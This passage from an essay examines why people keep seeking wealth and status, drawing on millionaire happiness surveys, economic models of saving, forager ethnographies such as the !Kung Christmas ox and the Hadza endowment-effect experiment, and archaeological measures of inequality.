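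Killingsworth's data suggest that money may give people a sense of control over their lives. That sense of control statistically accounted for 74% of the link between income and happiness. This fits the experiments in which people gave up money to keep control of a decision. If people want money because it brings control, it is an instrumental goal, but it remains useful long after they have paid for food and housing.

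### Happiness among millionaires

Few happiness surveys include many rich people. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses two surveys of about 2,000 millionaires each, which a research firm carried out in 17 countries for a large financial institution. In the first, people worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with their lives than those worth $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied than that lowest group, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. For those worth $15 million or more, the difference was 0.10 of a standard deviation and not quite statistically significant. In the second survey, only people worth at least $10 million were happier than those worth $1 million to $1.9 million, by 0.16 of a standard deviation.

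The millionaires expected much more from money. The second survey asked those who had rated their happiness below the top score of 10 how much richer they would need to be to move up one point. About 37% said no increase would be enough, 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. Many of them were also asked what would bring them to a 10, and the most common answer was ten times their present wealth. People worth more than $10 million answered much like people worth $1 million.

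Yet the happiest wealth group in that survey was only 0.31 points above the least happy. Many of these people seem to have overestimated what money would do for them, as Robson and Samuelson's model predicts. In Rayo and Becker's model, each success raises the standard for the next, which would also explain why the multiple did not fall as people got richer. But Donnelly and colleagues point out that "no increase" could mean either that someone was content with their wealth or that no realistic sum would be enough.

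In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation*, Killingsworth (2024) drew a more optimistic conclusion from some of the same evidence. He compared his American app users with two groups of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49. The larger group matches Donnelly and colleagues' first survey, and the smaller a 1985 study of people on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. On a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6. The wealthy were significantly more satisfied than app users who earned over $500,000 a year, and the gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people.

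It is hard to know how much of this jump comes from money. The wealthy people answered different surveys, in different years and mostly in other countries. About three quarters of the millionaires in the larger group reported personal incomes below $500,000, and more than a third reported less than $50,000, so many of them had lower incomes than the high earners who appeared less satisfied. Wealth may matter more than income, since a retired person can live well on savings. But average satisfaction across the millionaires' four wealth groups runs only from 5.79 to 5.97, and it should rise more than that if wealth mattered so much. A difference between the samples would explain both the large jump and the nearly flat line after it.

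### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal" lives. Only a minority wanted an unlimited amount, although economists often assume that human wants are unlimited. In 86% of the countries, most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less, and in some countries with as little as $1 million (Cosmos, *Who wants to be a billionaire?*).

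Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that unlimited wants were generally more common in countries that are more collectivist and more accepting of inequality, and less common in Britain. China has both characteristics, but few people there had unlimited wants.

These answers are easier to explain if people calculate how much money they could use than if everyone has an equally strong drive for wealth with no built-in stopping point. Ten million dollars invested at 3% above inflation yields $300,000 a year indefinitely, which would pay for nearly everything most people can imagine buying. The differences between countries suggest that people also learn what counts as enough, or at least what sounds greedy.

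But most people have never had anywhere near $10 million, so they were predicting when they would be content, and the millionaires' answers suggest that such predictions may be wrong. Most of those who already had $10 million and were asked about gaining another point of happiness named a sum they thought would bring it. Someone could sincerely choose $10 million at 25, then want $20 million after reaching it at 50.

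Some economists define unlimited wants this way, with new wants always replacing old ones. In a follow-up paper, *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno examined 16 years of American survey data on 11,865 people. They argue that earlier work found wants insatiable only by using highly selective parts of these data, and that the full set does not support the claim. They have had trouble publishing the result. According to their account in CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the main objection was that insatiability is a founding principle of economics and that disproving it would require very strong evidence. They reply that nobody has shown them strong evidence for it. Even if they are right about ordinary households, the survey does not show what people do when they have far more than they could spend.

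### Why the rich keep saving

In the standard economic account, the life-cycle model, people save to spend later. They build up wealth while they work and run it down when they are old. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared this model with four American surveys of household finances from 1983 to 1995. He found that, after some adjustments, it could describe the typical household reasonably well, but not the richest 1%.

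The richest households had far more wealth, relative to their incomes, than the model predicted, even when Carroll assumed that they cared as much about spending in the distant future as about spending today. They also made little use of annuities, contracts that pay an income until death. An annuity suits someone who wants to spend everything but doesn't know how long they will live. The average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities or similar assets, including pensions and the home. Among the richest 1%, the figure was 10%. The model predicted that people without annuities would be spending their wealth quickly by about age 80. In the surveys, the wealth of the richest 1% grew more slowly or stopped growing at around 65 but did not noticeably fall.

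The rich elderly don't seem to keep saving mainly for their children. Fortunes can pass down through generations, and in 1995 at least 11 households on the *Forbes* list included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. But in a 1992 survey, only 4% of the richest 1% named leaving an inheritance among their five most important reasons for saving, about the same as in the general population. Eight wealthy people spent three hours discussing why they saved and never mentioned it. People may not report their motives accurately, so the behavior of those without children is better evidence. Almost none of the rich elderly without children said that they usually spent more than their income or had done so in the past year. Among Americans who died in 1982 and owed estate tax, those without children left about as much on average as those with children.

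Carroll's solution was to assume that people get satisfaction from wealth itself. He called this the capitalist spirit model, after the sociologist Max Weber's account of the pursuit of wealth for its own sake. If *c* is what a person spends over a lifetime and *w* is what remains unspent, the person chooses between them to maximize

*c*^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (*w* + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α)

The first part is the satisfaction from spending, to which an extra dollar spent adds 1/*c*^ρ, and the second is the satisfaction from having wealth, to which an extra dollar kept adds 1/(*w* + γ)^α. When ρ is larger than α, the value of spending falls faster than the value of wealth, so people keep a growing share of their money as they get richer. Because of the constant γ, people with little money keep nothing, since keeping their first dollar would be worth less to them than spending it.

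As an invented example, suppose ρ is 2, α is 1 and γ is 1, with money measured in millions of dollars. A person spends everything if an extra dollar spent is always worth more than an extra dollar kept. Otherwise, they divide the money so that an extra dollar is worth the same spent or kept.

| Lifetime resources | Spent | Never spent | Share never spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | 0% |
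| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |
| $11 million | $3 million | $8 million | 73% |
| $29 million | $5 million | $24 million | 83% |
| $109 million | $10 million | $99 million | 91% |

Everyone in the table has the same preferences, but the desire for wealth affects behavior only in people rich enough to act on it. A person with $1 million behaves exactly as the life-cycle model predicts, so we could not detect the desire by watching them.

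Other economists have found that similar models fit the data well. Francis (2008) added capitalist-spirit preferences to a life-cycle model and reproduced much of the concentration of wealth in the United States, and how people keep accumulating wealth after they retire. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, report that macroeconomists increasingly use such models. But a good fit is weak evidence here, because a model that gives the rich a taste for holding wealth can be adjusted to produce nearly any amount of it.

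The model also does not explain why wealth satisfies people. Carroll concluded that the rich either regard accumulating it as an end in itself, or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or social status, that affects their behaviour in the same way. The second part of the formula could even represent the pleasure of leaving a bequest, if the person enjoys giving regardless of how much the heirs need. The data give us good reason to reject the idea that the rich save only for later consumption, but they do not show whether wealth is a final goal or an instrumental one.

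### Other reasons to keep a fortune

Caution explains some of the reluctance to spend wealth. Carroll notes that even a selfish person might avoid annuities because of a small chance of needing very expensive medical treatment. That risk could well explain why someone with $3 million is reluctant to spend it, but it is a much less plausible explanation for someone with $300 million, since hardly any illness could cost a large part of that.

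A fortune may also be a by-product of running a company. A founder who owns most of her firm gets richer as it grows, and she might lose control of the firm if she sold her shares to spend the money. She may want control for its own sake, or because she cares what the firm makes. Some companies issue founders shares with extra votes, so that they can sell most of their stake and still be in charge. A founder who has such shares and keeps far more than she needs for control must have some other reason for keeping the extra ones.

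Taxes also give people a reason to hold on to assets. In the United States, people owe tax on the rise in an asset's value only when they sell it, and if they die first, their heirs generally owe no income tax on that rise. An old man whose shares have gone up a hundredfold may therefore do better to keep them until he dies. But he could still borrow against them to spend more, so the tax rules help explain why he doesn't sell, but not why there is nothing he wants to spend the money on.

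In 2019 the economist Andreas Fagereng and three colleagues published a study of tax records covering Norway's whole population. Leaving out capital gains, richer households saved about the same share of their income as poorer ones. The rich accumulated wealth faster mainly because they kept assets that rose in value. Much of what looks like striving for wealth may therefore be people holding on to what they already own. Suppose a man of 80 has $100 million that earns 3% a year after inflation. To use it up by the age of 95, he would have to spend about $8.4 million a year, or $23,000 a day. He could easily spend less than that without wanting to be any richer.

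People may also want money to give away, and that use has no obvious limit. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died and said he would as soon leave his son a curse as "the almighty dollar". People like him might want a fortune of any size for altruistic reasons. But altruism doesn't easily explain the timing of many gifts. According to a Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, people often leave money to charity when they die, although giving it earlier would have earned an income tax deduction and let them enjoy the results. Some may expect their investments to grow and allow a larger gift later. Others probably like having the money while they are alive.

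These explanations can apply to different people, or to the same person at different ages, and together they might account for most large fortunes. But they don't provide a clear test of the calculation explanation. Someone who wanted money only for comfort should stop at some point, but money can also bring power and rank, and neither has an obvious ceiling. A person with $10 billion can buy a newspaper that a person with $1 billion can't, and someone with more can outbid either of them. A billionaire who wants to own the best football team in the country may therefore be calculating sensibly when he tries to make another billion.

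Studying rich people who have no more use for power or rank would be more informative. Carroll's childless elderly come closest to this group, and they did not spend down their wealth. But many may have feared illness or had little they wanted to buy, and some probably still enjoyed their neighbours' deference.

### Who becomes very rich

Even if we knew why billionaires keep pursuing wealth, their motives might not be typical, because people who want less money are less likely to become billionaires. Suppose that 1,000 people each have $1 million and can double their money as often as they like. Before each doubling, half of those still trying decide they have enough and stop. After ten doublings, only about one person is left, with just over $1 billion. A researcher who studied only billionaires would meet just this person and might conclude that the desire for wealth never runs out, although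 half of the original group were content with $1 million.

Luck and ability also affect who gets rich, and some people on the *Forbes* list may have wanted money no more than their neighbours did. But the selection must be fairly strong among people who made their own fortunes, since most of them had many chances to stop. Selection also affects the happiness studies. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that happier people are more likely to finish college, win promotion and earn more, so the small extra happiness of people worth $10 million could have come before the money. The surveys also reached only people willing to answer questions about their wealth.

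People who become rich without trying avoid part of this problem. The lottery studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite are small, and the prizes were modest by the standards of the very rich. In a 1978 study, 22 winners were no happier than people who had not won. In a 2007 study, 137 people who had won an average of about $200,000 were under more mental stress in the year they won, but their well-being had improved slightly two years later.

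Heirs provide better evidence, because some of them receive large fortunes. In both of Donnelly and colleagues' surveys, people who traced more of their wealth to inheritance or marriage were slightly less happy than those who had earned more of it. An inherited dollar buys as much as an earned one, so the difference might mean that people value what earning money shows about them. But the effect was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and heirs may differ from earners in other ways.

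The behavior of heirs is more revealing. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies that found that people who receive a large inheritance are less likely to go on working. We would expect this if they had been working mainly for what money buys. It doesn't rule out a drive for wealth, since an heir who stops working may still check the value of his shares every morning and refuse to sell any. But if such a drive exists, it is too weak in many people to keep them working once they can afford to stop.

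## Field studies of foragers who prevent dominance and accumulation

These surveys and tax records all come from societies where people can keep what they earn. Researchers have studied foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, to learn what happens to the desire for wealth where almost nothing is worth keeping. Some foraging groups have hardly any differences in wealth and nobody who can give orders. People there may never have come to want wealth or power, or they may want both and be unable to get them.

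### Why some foragers own so little

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania, divided foraging societies into two kinds in a 1982 paper that ASA's obituary *James Woodburn (1934–2022)* calls his most influential. In an immediate-return society, people use what they get from their work almost at once and care little about property. In a delayed-return society, they also do work that benefits them later, such as building a fish trap or drying salmon for the winter, and they need some assurance that the trap and the salmon will still be theirs. Some foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America stored food and had social ranks and slaves.

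Woodburn, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, wrote that immediate-return societies "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status, except those between men and women. The Hadza were one of his examples. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) describes Hadza camps of about 30 people, who move every four to six weeks when the food nearby runs low. They own what they can carry, such as bows, knives and animal skins. They don't store food, and they divide what comes into camp almost evenly.

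Suppose a hunter with a family of five works extra days and brings 30 kilograms more meat into a camp of 30 people. His family gets 5 kilograms of it, which they have to eat within days. If he makes a second knife instead, someone who has none will ask for it and expect to get it. Anthropologists call this demand sharing, and Apicella and colleagues compare it to a tax of nearly 100%. The hunter can't use his surplus to gain power over others either, because nobody depends on him alone for food, and anyone who dislikes him can move to another camp.

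These conditions would keep the Hadza from getting rich whatever they wanted. Anthropologists in the 1960s explained equality among foragers mainly by the effect of such conditions, which *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) calls automatic levelling. If that were the whole explanation, we could not infer anything about their desires from the lack of rich Hadza. But Woodburn, Boehm and Richard Lee, who worked with the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, thought that foragers also keep one another equal on purpose. Foragers who do this presumably expect that someone would otherwise try to rise above the rest.

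### The Christmas ox

*Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes the best-known example, which Lee experienced himself. He had spent a year studying how the !Kung got their food and had refused to share his own, so as not to affect what he was measuring. His neighbours thought him a miser because he kept two months of canned goods while they rarely had a day's food on hand. To thank them, he bought the largest ox he could find for the Christmas feast. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough to give each of the 150 expected guests at least four pounds of meat.

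For the next ten days, people came to tell Lee that the ox was a bag of bones. An old man with a reputation for violence warned that there would be fights over so little meat. Lee believed them and looked for a second animal, but could not find one. On Christmas morning, the first cut into the breast exposed about two inches of fat. When Lee pointed this out, the man with the knife answered that the animal was thin, sick and dead, and everyone burst out laughing. They ate for two days and nights, and nobody went home hungry.

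Lee asked afterwards why they had done it and learned that they treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a big animal should come home, sit down quietly and, when someone asks, say that he saw nothing much, perhaps a tiny animal. The others then know he has done well. When they go with him to fetch the meat, they complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. He has to agree and suggest leaving the carcass for the hyenas. Then they butcher the animal, carry it home and share it.

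Tomazo, a hunter and healer, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, and that some day his pride will make him kill someone. People call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle". Lee saw that he had been a good target himself because he was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut off people who didn't cooperate with him.

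An insulted hunter keeps the group's respect, since the joke works only because everyone knows that the kill is a good one. But the insults stop him from claiming that respect openly, and perhaps from turning it into a right to give orders. In the terms used here, the !Kung allow status but guard against power. The custom of giving credit for a kill to the owner of the first arrow to hit the animal has a similar effect. The owner also gets the tense job of dividing the meat, and because men often trade arrows, he may not have been on the hunt.

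As a claim about motives, Tomazo's explanation fits more than one of the three accounts. He may have meant that young men already want to be chiefs and that success gives them the opportunity. But he said that the hunter *comes to* think of himself as a chief after killing a lot of meat, which sounds more as if success creates the desire.

### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Boehm, who had studied both tribal peoples and wild chimpanzees, argued that equality among foragers is a form of domination. A few strong males dominate a chimpanzee group, whereas foragers join together to dominate anyone who tries to gain that kind of power. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

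Boehm spent 1981 and 1982 looking through ethnographies of hundreds of small-scale societies at Harvard, and his 1993 article drew on 48 of them. He says in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm 1999) that he did not sample them formally. Useful descriptions were scarce, so he took any source that described ordinary members of a group restraining someone who wanted to dominate them. He also looked for small groups in which one person held substantial authority. The collection shows that sanctions exist on several continents, but it can't show how often people use them.

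| Sanction | A case that Boehm collected |
|---|---|
| Ridicule | When a Hadza man tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that he amused them |
| Disobedience | The Arapaho of North America let a chief they no longer respected keep his title, but ignored his orders |
| Temporary exile | The Aranda of Australia sent away an older man for several weeks after he tried to take over other people's ritual rights |
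| Desertion | The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent |
| Killing | The Netsilik Inuit executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them |

Killing is more common in these groups than their mild manners might suggest. The 1993 article excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* mentions !Kung communities that executed extremely aggressive men, and a Yaruro chief in South America whose people killed him for making his own deals with outsiders. Woodburn thought fear of being killed helped keep the Hadza equal, because a man with a grudge can ambush even the strongest enemy at little risk.

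Boehm concluded that humans have an inherited tendency to dominate others, which foragers suppress but do not eliminate. He thought this solved a puzzle that Bruce Knauft had posed in 1991. Great apes live in hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms and states, which began to spread about 5,000 years ago, but the foragers in between seem to have lived as equals for a very long time. It would be odd if humans had lost a desire for dominance and then suddenly regained it. On Boehm's account, humans always had the desire, but ordinary people's ability to unite against those who acted on it changed.

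### Does everyone want to dominate?

The evidence that foragers sanction people who seek power is better than the evidence that everyone wants power. In several hundred ethnographies, Boehm found only a few detailed accounts of open crises within a group over someone who wanted power. He explains that people usually restrain themselves because they expect ridicule or worse, and that anthropologists who stay for a year or two would miss rare crises. This is plausible, but it means that peaceful and violent bands support his theory equally.

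Boehm also tends to see resistance to domination where other explanations are plausible. In 1961 he visited a Navajo healer who had promised to tell him about a secret subject, and gave the healer a watermelon about ten minutes after arriving. The visit ended early, and the healer never received him again. Boehm's interpreter explained that he had offered the gift far too soon. Boehm later described this as violating an egalitarian code, but the healer may simply have thought him rude.

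People may guard against bullies even if few of them would bully anyone themselves. Suppose only one man in 20 would like to rule the others. Boehm estimates that a typical band has about half a dozen adult hunters. If these men were spread at random among bands, 26% of bands with six hunters would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁶), and someone who moved between bands throughout life would almost certainly meet several. It would then make sense for every band to have customs against bullying.

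Robert Kelly, in a 1995 survey of foragers, denied that people have an innate tendency to dominate and thought inequality came from people trying to maximize their fitness. Boehm replied that in animals that compete face to face, selection works by favouring tendencies to threaten and to submit, so Kelly could not accept competition for fitness and leave those tendencies out. Boehm is right that some motive must produce the behaviour, for the reasons Tooby and Cosmides gave against treating people as fitness-maximizers, but it need not be a wish to dominate. A man who wanted meat and a wife, and saw that threats would get them, would behave in much the same way as one who wanted to dominate.

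Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, reject the idea of the noble savage and attribute relative equality to self-interest, including concern for status, access to resources and autonomy. They argue that processes including demand sharing, risk pooling, moving camp and building a reputation for generosity maintain this equality.

Such processes could work even if nobody valued equality. A man who asks for meat wants to eat. The hunter who hands it over gives up something that would soon rot, avoids a quarrel, and can expect a share when he comes home with nothing. Games that the anthropologist Frank Marlowe ran in Hadza camps support this account. Players divided money with an anonymous campmate who had no say in the split, and nobody could ask them for more. They usually kept most of the money, although they shared food widely in daily life.

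Self-interest would also explain why people resist being ruled, whether or not they would like to rule. When Lee asked about headmen, a !Kung man told him that each of them was headman over himself. Similarly, Lammers and colleagues found that people mostly want power as freedom from other people's influence. Boehm agrees that foragers value their autonomy and thinks this moves them to unite, but he holds that they would also enjoy dominating others if they could.

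Reports about leaders give mixed evidence on whether people want leadership for what it brings. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung had little desire to be headman, a position that required generosity and care not to stand out. That fits the idea, since the position brought headmen so little. But Arapaho chiefs, who had to be forceful with whites and humble at home, are said to have hated the humility. At least some of them apparently wanted to assert themselves over their own people and held back only because they had to.

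### Competing for respect

People who are kept from giving orders can still want admiration. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich distinguish dominance, which rests on aggression and intimidation, from prestige, which people earn through competence or the benefits they provide. Most of the sanctions in Boehm's collection target dominance, or boasting that might lead to it. Foragers generally praise and respect good hunters, and Boehm reports that the !Kung do too.

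Woodburn's statement that immediate-return societies eliminate distinctions of status therefore seems too strong, at least if status means respect. Some of the disagreement is about words, since both anthropologists and the people they study dispute what equality means (Laws 2022, *Egalitarianism*). The title of Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's article similarly distinguishes practices that limit inequality from actual equality. These practices also serve some people better than others. In a commentary on the article, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou argue that a person's social position affects how far they can take part in the practices. Boehm likewise found that the equality foragers defend is often mainly between male heads of household, some of whom dominate their wives.

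In these groups, people often gain status by giving wealth away. Among the Assiniboin of the northern plains, the chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. An Ojibwa chief provided for needy families from his own supplies or arranged for others to help. Someone who wanted both status and goods would have had to choose, and those who became leaders chose status, or at least acted as if they had. This is good evidence that the desire for status doesn't depend on a desire for wealth. It also suggests that many people elsewhere may seek wealth because their neighbours admire the rich.

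It is less clear that foragers want respect for its own sake. A hunter with a good name may find it easier to marry, and his campmates may look after him when he is ill. In a group of 30 people who will keep meeting for the rest of their lives, a good name is more useful than applause was to the Pennsylvania students who paid for it. The field studies show that people compete for respect even without money or offices to win, but not whether they would still do so if respect were useless.

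### Attachment to possessions in Hadza camps

Apicella and colleagues tested the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more because one owns them, which is closer to the desire for wealth. In a 1989 experiment, about 90% of people given either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar kept it when offered the other in exchange, while people who could choose freely split about evenly between the two. If the endowment effect were a fixed part of human nature, foragers with few possessions should show it too.

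The Hadza allowed a good comparison because tourism had reached only some of them. Camps near the village of Mangola, north-east of Lake Eyasi, are close enough to the safari parks for tour companies to visit. About one car of tourists a week came in the high season of 1995, and 10 to 20 a week came in 2010, the year of the experiment. Hadza there made extra bows and arrows to sell and bought food and alcohol in the village. Tourists rarely went to the camps on the other sides of the lake because getting there could take days of off-road driving.

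Apicella ran the experiment on her last day in each camp, when researchers normally hand out presents (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013, *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*). She gave each of 91 adults one of two packages of biscuits and asked whether they would like to exchange it for the other. She then did the same with two lighters. Since the items were assigned at random, people with no special attachment to what they owned should have exchanged it about half the time.

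| | Isolated camps | Camps near Mangola |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 45 | 46 |
| Share of offers to exchange that they accepted | 53% | 25% |
| 95% confidence interval | 43% to 64% | 16% to 34% |

The isolated Hadza showed no endowment effect, though the interval does not rule out a small one. Those near Mangola showed a clear effect. The results were similar for biscuits and lighters. In one version of the experiment, people watched a coin toss determine which item was theirs and did not hold it before deciding. The camps still differed in this version, but somewhat less.

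Apicella and colleagues think migration can't explain much of the difference, because nearly everyone who was more attached to their possessions would have had to move towards the tourists. Few people seem to have moved between the tourist camps and the camps west of the lake, since only 3.8% of social ties in those camps connected the two areas. Greater familiarity with biscuits and lighters probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the isolated camps closer to the village did not show more of the effect than those farther away.

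The study's main limitation is that tourism changed many things at once. The Hadza near Mangola bought and sold goods, worked for pay, saw new products and watched how Westerners behaved, and Apicella and colleagues stress that they can't tell which of these mattered. The study also included only eight camps, so any other difference between the two areas could have affected the result. When the analysis controlled for distance from the village, the estimated effect of living near Mangola was about the same size but only marginally significant.

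An inherited tendency could also exist without appearing in the isolated camps. Researchers have found an endowment effect in capuchin monkeys, in young American children, and in chimpanzees, though in chimpanzees they found it for food but not for toys. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the tendency might be very old and that forager life suppresses it, for example because people who may have to give up a knife at any time learn not to get attached to it. Or it might appear only in some environments, including laboratories where monkeys learn to trade tokens.

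Attachment to one's possessions also differs from wanting more of them. Someone might readily swap one package of biscuits for another and still want a hundred packages. The experiment therefore tests attachment, which is one possible part of a love of wealth, and suggests that it depends heavily on experience.

### Whether human ancestors lived this way

Boehm uses living foragers as a guide to the human past, as do Apicella and colleagues. If all ancestral humans had lived like the Hadza, they would have had no stored wealth, so selection could hardly have favoured a liking for it. Selection could still have favoured a desire for respect, or a wish to dominate that a group had to keep in check.

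Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, call this picture of the past the nomadic-egalitarian model and argue that it is too simple. They reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found that people without agriculture often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than the model assumes. They infer from 27 Middle Stone Age sites that such societies probably existed throughout the Late Pleistocene, which began about 130,000 years ago, and perhaps earlier. The !Kung and the Hadza may therefore be unrepresentative, particularly since farmers and herders have taken over much of the richest land elsewhere. Lee's !Kung also had contact with herders, at whose cattle posts they had gathered every December since the 1930s.

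*Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* proposes that people in the last Ice Age deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons. If so, the period's rich burials, which archaeologists often take as signs of rank, could reflect power that people held for only part of the year.

If human ancestors lived in such varied ways, an evolved liking for wealth is more plausible than the nomadic-egalitarian model would allow. Selection would have had about 5,000 generations, over 130,000 years, to act wherever people stored food. But variety also strengthens the argument, from Rayo and Robson's model, that selection would leave individuals to judge for themselves whether to store food. The case for an evolved desire for status depends less on which kind of society was typical, because people can earn respect in any of them. Estimating how unequal these early societies were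 in wealth requires measurements from houses and graves.

### When storing begins to pay

In 1999 Lee returned to the site of his Christmas feast. By then the people there, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi, had a school, a clinic and a well with a diesel pump, and most had replaced their grass huts with mud-walled houses. They got only a third of their food from hunting and gathering. They had built up small herds of cattle in the 1970s and 1980s. After a cattle disease broke out in 1995, the government destroyed every herd in the district and paid the owners in cash, but the Ju/'hoansi were slow to buy new animals.

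This fits the calculation explanation of wealth fairly well. People who had owned almost nothing began to keep cattle once they were settling down and could look after them, much as the Hadza near Mangola began to make spare bows once tourists would pay for them. A strong drive for wealth would also explain why they started, but we would then expect them to replace the cattle quickly when they had the money. Lee does not say why they waited. They may have feared another outbreak, and he notes that many found paid work more attractive than farming.

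The acquired-end explanation predicts that a desire for wealth should take time to form after storable goods arrive. The Hadza experiment comes closest to supporting this, because Hadza with different experiences differed in how attached they were to their possessions. The difference appeared in adults, perhaps within only a few years, so attitudes to property don't seem to depend entirely on childhood. But nobody has followed the same people over time to see whether attachment to what they own becomes a desire for more.

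On status, the foragers offer more support for the drive explanation, though most of it is indirect. If children came to want whatever adults reward, generations of mockery should have left the !Kung with little desire to boast or take charge. Yet Tomazo thought that each successful young man still needed mockery to cool his heart. However, !Kung adults also respect good hunters, and a young man could learn from that respect to want more of it. A man could also boast or try to take charge because he calculated that a chief would eat better than his neighbours.

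## Archaeological and cross-society records of when wealth began to accumulate

Anthropologists have watched only a few groups of foragers begin to accumulate wealth, while archaeologists can follow the same change in hundreds of settlements over thousands of years. But archaeologists have to infer who was rich from houses, storage pits and graves.

### Measuring inequality from house floors

The usual measure of wealth inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same amount and close to 1 when one household has nearly everything. To calculate it, we find the difference between each pair of households, average these differences, and divide by twice the mean. Suppose a village has five houses with floors of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 square metres. The ten pairs differ by 20 on average and the mean floor area is 40, so the Gini is 20/80, or 0.25. If the floors measured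 20, 20, 20, 40 and 100, the mean would still be 40 but the Gini would be 0.45.

Archaeologists estimate wealth from floor area because houses survive in most parts of the world and belong to households, whereas grave goods belong to one person's funeral. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, compared ancient houses with modern American ones. They concluded that before industrialisation, floor area was a reasonable guide to a household's income but understated differences in wealth. They found that storage took up a smaller share of the space in larger houses, and they think richer households turned their surplus into coins, precious objects or favours owed by others, which need little room.

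Floor area can also be a misleading measure of wealth. Part of the Greek town of Olynthos followed a planned grid, and its Gini in 374 BC was only 0.18, below the average for sites with no farming at all. *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology* emphasises that the result also depends on which houses are compared. If every house in one village has 30 square metres and every house in the next has 90, each village has a Gini of 0, but a large sample from both has a Gini of about 0.25. Mobile people left few measurable houses, so the samples include too few of the foragers who probably owned least.

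The Gini coefficient has a more basic limitation as evidence of what people want, because it measures how unequally wealth is divided and not how much people accumulate. A village where every family hoards equally has the same Gini as one where nobody hoards.

### Which kinds of wealth pass from parent to child

Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, measured wealth directly in 21 societies, most of them recent enough for anthropologists to have lived there. Five were foragers, four horticulturalists (who garden without ploughs and have plenty of land), four herders and eight farmers. The researchers counted three kinds of wealth: material (land, livestock and household goods), embodied (strength, body weight, skill and number of surviving children) and relational (ties to people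 who share food or give other help).

They then estimated how closely children's wealth followed their parents'. In their model, with wealth in logarithms,

child's wealth = *β* × parents' wealth + (1 − *β*) × average wealth + luck

A family's good or bad luck ends with the generation that had it if *β* is 0, but builds up over the generations if *β* is close to 1, so that a herd that grew in a few wet years still benefits the grandchildren. Inequality, measured as the variance of log wealth, settles at the variance of luck divided by 1 − *β*². A *β* of 0.19 adds only 4% to the inequality that luck creates in one generation, while a *β* of 0.67 adds 81%.

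Across all the societies, *β* averaged 0.37 for material wealth, 0.19 for relational wealth and 0.12 for embodied wealth. The table compares the four economies. Its last two columns combine the three kinds of wealth, weighted by how much each contributed to a household's well-being.

| Economy | Weight of material wealth | *β* for material wealth | *β* for all wealth | Gini for all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
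| Foragers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Horticulturalists | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Even foragers started life unequal. A child of the richest tenth of foragers or horticulturalists was more than three times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child of the poorest tenth. Among farmers the ratio was about 11, and among herders it was over 20.

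The horticulturalists grew crops but were hardly more unequal than foragers, so growing food is not enough to produce large differences in wealth. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on owning land and livestock.

Some of these figures are rough. The weights come from the judgement of anthropologists who knew each society, although survey data from other societies gave similar weights for material wealth. The forager figure for material wealth comes entirely from Lamalera, a settled Indonesian fishing village where people own shares in boats, so it is not evidence about mobile groups such as the Hadza.

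The equation has no term for desire. Two societies whose members wanted cattle equally badly could differ greatly in inequality because one let sons inherit herds and the other slaughtered the cattle at funerals, as some herders in Madagascar do. Desire could still affect *β*, since parents have to decide what to hand on. The kinds of wealth that mattered most in a society were also the kinds that passed most strongly from parent to child, with a correlation of 0.48. This may be because parents worked out what their children would need, but land and cattle are also easier to hand over than a strong grip or good aim.

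### From the first farms to the first cities

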